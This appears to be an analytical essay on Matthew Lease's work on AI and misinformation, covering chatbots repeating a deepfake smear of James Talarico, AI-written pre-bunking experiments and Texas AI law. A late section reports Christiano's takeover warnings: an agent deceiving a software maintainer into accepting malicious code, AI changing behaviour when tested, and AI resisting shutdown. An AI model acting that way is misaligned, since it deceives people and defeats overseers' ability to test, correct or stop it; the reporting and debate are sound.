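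The MIT data give this reply some support. Participants were better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards if the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (p = 0.047). But this is a correlation, its p-value is just under the usual threshold, and it is one of many the researchers tested. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is not enough either, because the MIT participants did that in every session. The 2018 experiments did not test whether people judged claims better after they stopped using the prototype.

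Guiding questions also take time, and Danry calls the choice a trade-off between speed and effort. The best balance probably differs between Lease's two audiences. Professional fact-checkers practise their judgment every day and want to work faster, so a tool that quickly gathers evidence carries less risk for them. Members of the public who ask a chatbot whether a story is true get much less practice, and they are also the least likely to want a lesson instead of an answer.

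## Generative AI, misinformation and public understanding

### A cause of misinformation and a tool against it

In his 2020 position paper, Lease warned that people were building AI to spread false information, especially through emotional and visual appeals that provoke quick responses. He argued that researchers should anticipate how others might misuse a new technology and design countermeasures in advance.

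Three years later, when Good Systems asked Lease for an exciting development, he chose large language models, because people can describe a task in ordinary words and get a custom AI tool without programming. These models also make such misuse easier, and his colleague Peter Stone pointed out on the same page that people with ill intentions had gained access to the latest tools too.

In Good Systems' *Elections in the Age of AI* (2024), which came out four days before the US presidential election, Lease said that people respond fairly well to false information after the fact. But he was worried about speed, and asked what people could do if a false story spread widely on Election Day before anyone had checked it.

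His project's own tools would shorten that delay but not remove it, because people would still have to do the checking, which takes time. The team has explored using AI to sort large amounts of content so that fact-checkers can start with the most relevant claims. It also built Entendre, a tool for finding accounts that behave like bots, for instance by posting in very high volume.

### The Talarico video

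An incident during a 2026 Texas election closely resembled the case Lease had described. On 20 October a probably AI-generated video appeared online in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until the social media platform X suspended the account that had posted it. Independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long history of fake whistleblower videos.

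Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked the video on 21 October, after the real man whose name it used said he was not the person on screen. A one-day turnaround is quick for fact-checkers, but early voting had begun on 19 October, so some Texans could have watched the video and voted before they saw any correction. Early voting extends the period of risk from the single day Lease described to about two weeks. The number of views does not show how many people believed the video, let alone changed their vote.

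Chatbots can also repeat false stories, a problem Lease had not mentioned. The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results all repeated the false claim, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The Council on Foreign Relations blames a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but reliable reporting about it is not yet available.

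AI Overview also cited sources that did not mention the matter. Lease wants AI to show its evidence, and a list of links looks like evidence. Readers who opened these links could have seen that they did not support the answer, but many people never open them.

### Search engines, chatbots and users' beliefs

In 2018 Lease asked how a search engine should balance results that match people's beliefs against results that challenge them, without driving users to a competitor. He wondered whether specialised search engines would soon rank results to suit an audience's politics. He also wanted researchers to measure the harm that search results do, including how severe it is and how many people it affects. He posed these as research questions and did not answer them.

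A chatbot makes the choice starker because it usually gives one answer instead of a page of links. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US public radio network NPR tested how chatbots respond when a user's question contains a false belief. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

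The chatbots challenged users more than Lease might have feared. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

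That comparison used lenient standards for both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results passed if just one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, and a chatbot passed if it challenged the story anywhere in its answer. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and did not add a caution until its sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

Timing probably explains why chatbots did better here than on the Talarico video. The false stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard had already written fact-checks of them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce. Chatbots can therefore spread fact-checkers' work widely once it exists, but they are least dependable in the first hours after a false story appears,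 when Lease most wanted help.

NPR also describes a study in *Nature* that is relevant to his question about matching beliefs. AI models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media. So people can get answers that match the dominant views around them even if no company intended to personalise the results.

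### Warning voters in advance

If fact-checkers cannot respond quickly enough, they could warn people before a rumour reaches them. This approach, which psychologists call *pre-bunking*, exposes people to a weakened version of a false claim along with the facts, much as a vaccine exposes them to a weakened virus. Experts take a long time to write warnings for every rumour, so researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Caltech and Cambridge tried using AI to write them.

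Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested the idea on 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024. They gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a set of official facts about election security and an article promoting an election rumour, and instructed it to write a warning. Some participants read the warning, while others read an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart, that promoted one of five rumours.

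| Average rating, 0 to 10 | No warning: before → after | AI-written warning: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour (all five) | 4.89 → 5.32 | 4.85 → 4.78 |
| Belief in the voter-roll rumour | 4.78 → 5.79 | 4.68 → 4.73 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | 6.62 → 6.25 | 6.69 → 6.52 |

The warnings mostly stopped the articles from persuading people and did little to reduce beliefs they already held. Compared with no warning, they lowered belief in the rumours by about half a point, and they worked for Republicans, Democrats and independents. A week later, the effect on belief was smaller but still statistically significant, while the benefit for confidence in the vote count was not significant. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, however, describes the effect on election confidence as still measurable after a week.

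The researchers also report that warnings written entirely by AI worked as well as those that people had reviewed, but the evidence for this is weaker. They refined their instructions to the model by hand on one rumour, about voter fraud, then reused those instructions for the other four without further review. The reviewed and unreviewed warnings therefore dealt with different rumours, so a difference between the rumours could hide a difference in the quality of the warnings. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, acknowledges that people also did essential work beforehand. Experts wrote the instructions and a government agency supplied the facts.

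This involves people differently from the review of outputs that Lease recommends, and it is much faster. But people who had read such a warning might also disbelieve an accurate report of a real problem at the polls. The experiment did not measure this risk, because all five articles promoted false rumours.

The method would have been of limited use against the Talarico video, because the model needs both the rumour and reliable facts about it. However, Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, so officials could have warned voters to expect another fake whistleblower. This experiment did not test whether such a general warning works as well as one about a specific rumour.

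### Hype, fear and public understanding

In 2023 Good Systems also asked Lease for the most pressing ethical concern about AI, and he chose poor public understanding of it. He said that people who do not know what AI can do, or how it is likely to change, will struggle to avoid "unrealistic hype" and "exaggerated fears" based on sensationalism instead of informed reason. He said they will also find it hard to debate investment and regulation sensibly. He gave misinformation and disinformation as a second concern for a similar reason, that a democracy depends on well-informed people.

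According to the Texas House of Representatives, Lease told legislators in 2024 that unrealistic expectations of AI had twice been followed by "AI winters", or sharp falls in interest and investment. He described the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, whose developers asked specialists such as doctors how they made decisions and turned the answers into if-then rules, which could not handle complex cases. According to the committee's account, today's excessive hype could lead to disillusionment again.

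Two cycles are not much to base a prediction on. By late 2026 there had been no third winter, and AI systems were far more capable than when he testified. A fall in investment would show that investors had expected too much, not that AI is weak or harmless. Lease also described an opposite error, the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a technology as AI once it works well and so underestimate how far the field has come.

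Lease's remark about exaggerated fears is harder to judge because he did not say which fears he meant. Neither that answer nor the committee's account of his testimony gives his view on whether AI could cause human extinction. On the same 2023 page, his colleague Junfeng Jiao, a former chair of Good Systems, chose *alignment*, the problem of making AI act in line with human ethics, as the most pressing concern. Jiao included in this the safety of a possible "super intelligence" smarter than all humans combined.

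In Toronto in November 2026, two prominent researchers made a much stronger case for severe fears. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals while people are powerless to stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

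Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, sets out some of the reasoning. Training rewards AI for high scores, which is not the same as making it want to help people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who appeared with Christiano, compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Christiano also cited a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code online. It then used a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to convince the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable.

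In another lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can also recognise when people are testing them and change their behaviour, so a good test result may be falsely reassuring. He wants developers to stop training bigger models until they have better ways to slow down later, Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

Christiano and Hinton support these severe fears with arguments and observed behaviour, so the fears are not the sensationalism Lease complained about. They could still be wrong. The coin flip is Christiano's personal estimate, and deceiving one software maintainer falls far short of overpowering governments. Christiano's scenario also overlaps with Lease's concern about misinformation, because Christiano expects that an AI system resisting a shutdown could confuse people about whether AI, a company or the government was to blame.

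### Who should act

In 2024 Lease told Good Systems that people remain responsible for getting their information from "respected providers", and advised them to pause before sharing something with a friend. His colleague Josephine Lukito, who studies political misinformation, also wants people to learn more about AI, but she said that companies and governments need to do more too.

The advice about respected providers does little to help people who distrust established news organisations, and Lease observed in 2020 that many people do. It is also hard to know when to be suspicious. CNS Maryland's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which more than half of Americans were not confident they could detect AI-generated content. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study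 in which people found deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images made with AI) at least as credible as real videos.

Someone who paused and asked Google about the Talarico video the next morning was following the spirit of Lease's advice, but may still have got the false claim back as an answer. Pausing still helps if it stops someone from sharing the video. But only X could suspend the account, and only Google and Microsoft could correct their products.

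Lease seems fairly optimistic about companies. According to the Texas House of Representatives' account of his testimony, he said many are adopting safeguards because they want to be both successful and safe. He works part-time for Amazon, but what companies did in 2026 is a better test of this claim than his ties are. Google and Microsoft may well have wanted to be safe, and in September both announced safeguards for the midterm elections, but their tools still repeated the Talarico story in October.

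The committee lists regulation among Lease's eight recommendations, so he did not leave everything to individuals and companies. The following year Texas passed H.B. 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Other witnesses made some of the same recommendations, so any resemblance between his recommendations and the law is not evidence that he shaped it.

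| Lease's recommendation, as the committee lists it | What H.B. 149 does |
|---|---|
| Disclose sources of training data | Lets the attorney general request a description of the data after a complaint, but requires no public disclosure |
| Use high-quality data | Sets no standard |
| Keep humans in the loop | Does not require human review |
| Reduce bias, for instance with diverse data and teams | Bans AI that someone develops or deploys with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
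| Consider privacy and security | Restricts government use of biometric data, such as fingerprints, to identify people |
| Prepare the workforce through education | Provides AI training for state agencies and local governments only |
| Create comprehensive regulation | Bans certain uses, with fines of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured |
| Form partnerships between universities, industry and government | Creates an advisory council and a programme for testing AI under relaxed rules, but requires no partnerships |

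The largest gap concerns bias. Lease told the committee that "the world is a biased place" and that AI learns this bias from its data, so a developer can build an unfair system without meaning to. H.B. 149 addresses only intentional discrimination, and under the bill, unequal effects alone are not enough to prove intent. A company that carelessly trained a hiring tool on unrepresentative data could comply with the law and still cause the harm he described.

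The law does have a transparency rule that is not on his list. State agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it is obvious, and health-care providers must disclose their use of AI in treatment. People therefore learn that AI is involved, but not how far to rely on it. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chatbots.

H.B. 149 also does not mention political advertising, which Lease had raised in November 2024. Discussing a Republican advertisement that used AI-generated images of a future under President Biden, he said that no law yet required political advertisers to disclose their use of such content. This was true of federal law. The Federal Election Commission had declined that September to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission had proposed but not adopted a disclosure rule for broadcasters.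 Several states, including Michigan and Florida, already required labels on some of these advertisements, so he was wrong if he meant state law as well. Texas did not require labels, though since 2019 it had been a crime there to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result.

A labelling law would work best against advertisers whom the state can identify. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* that in June 2026 a conservative nonprofit released several AI-generated advertisements attacking Talarico. A regulator could identify such a group and fine it for leaving off a label. The people behind the October video were passing it off as real, so they would never have labelled it, and Texas has little hope of prosecuting a group linked to Russia.
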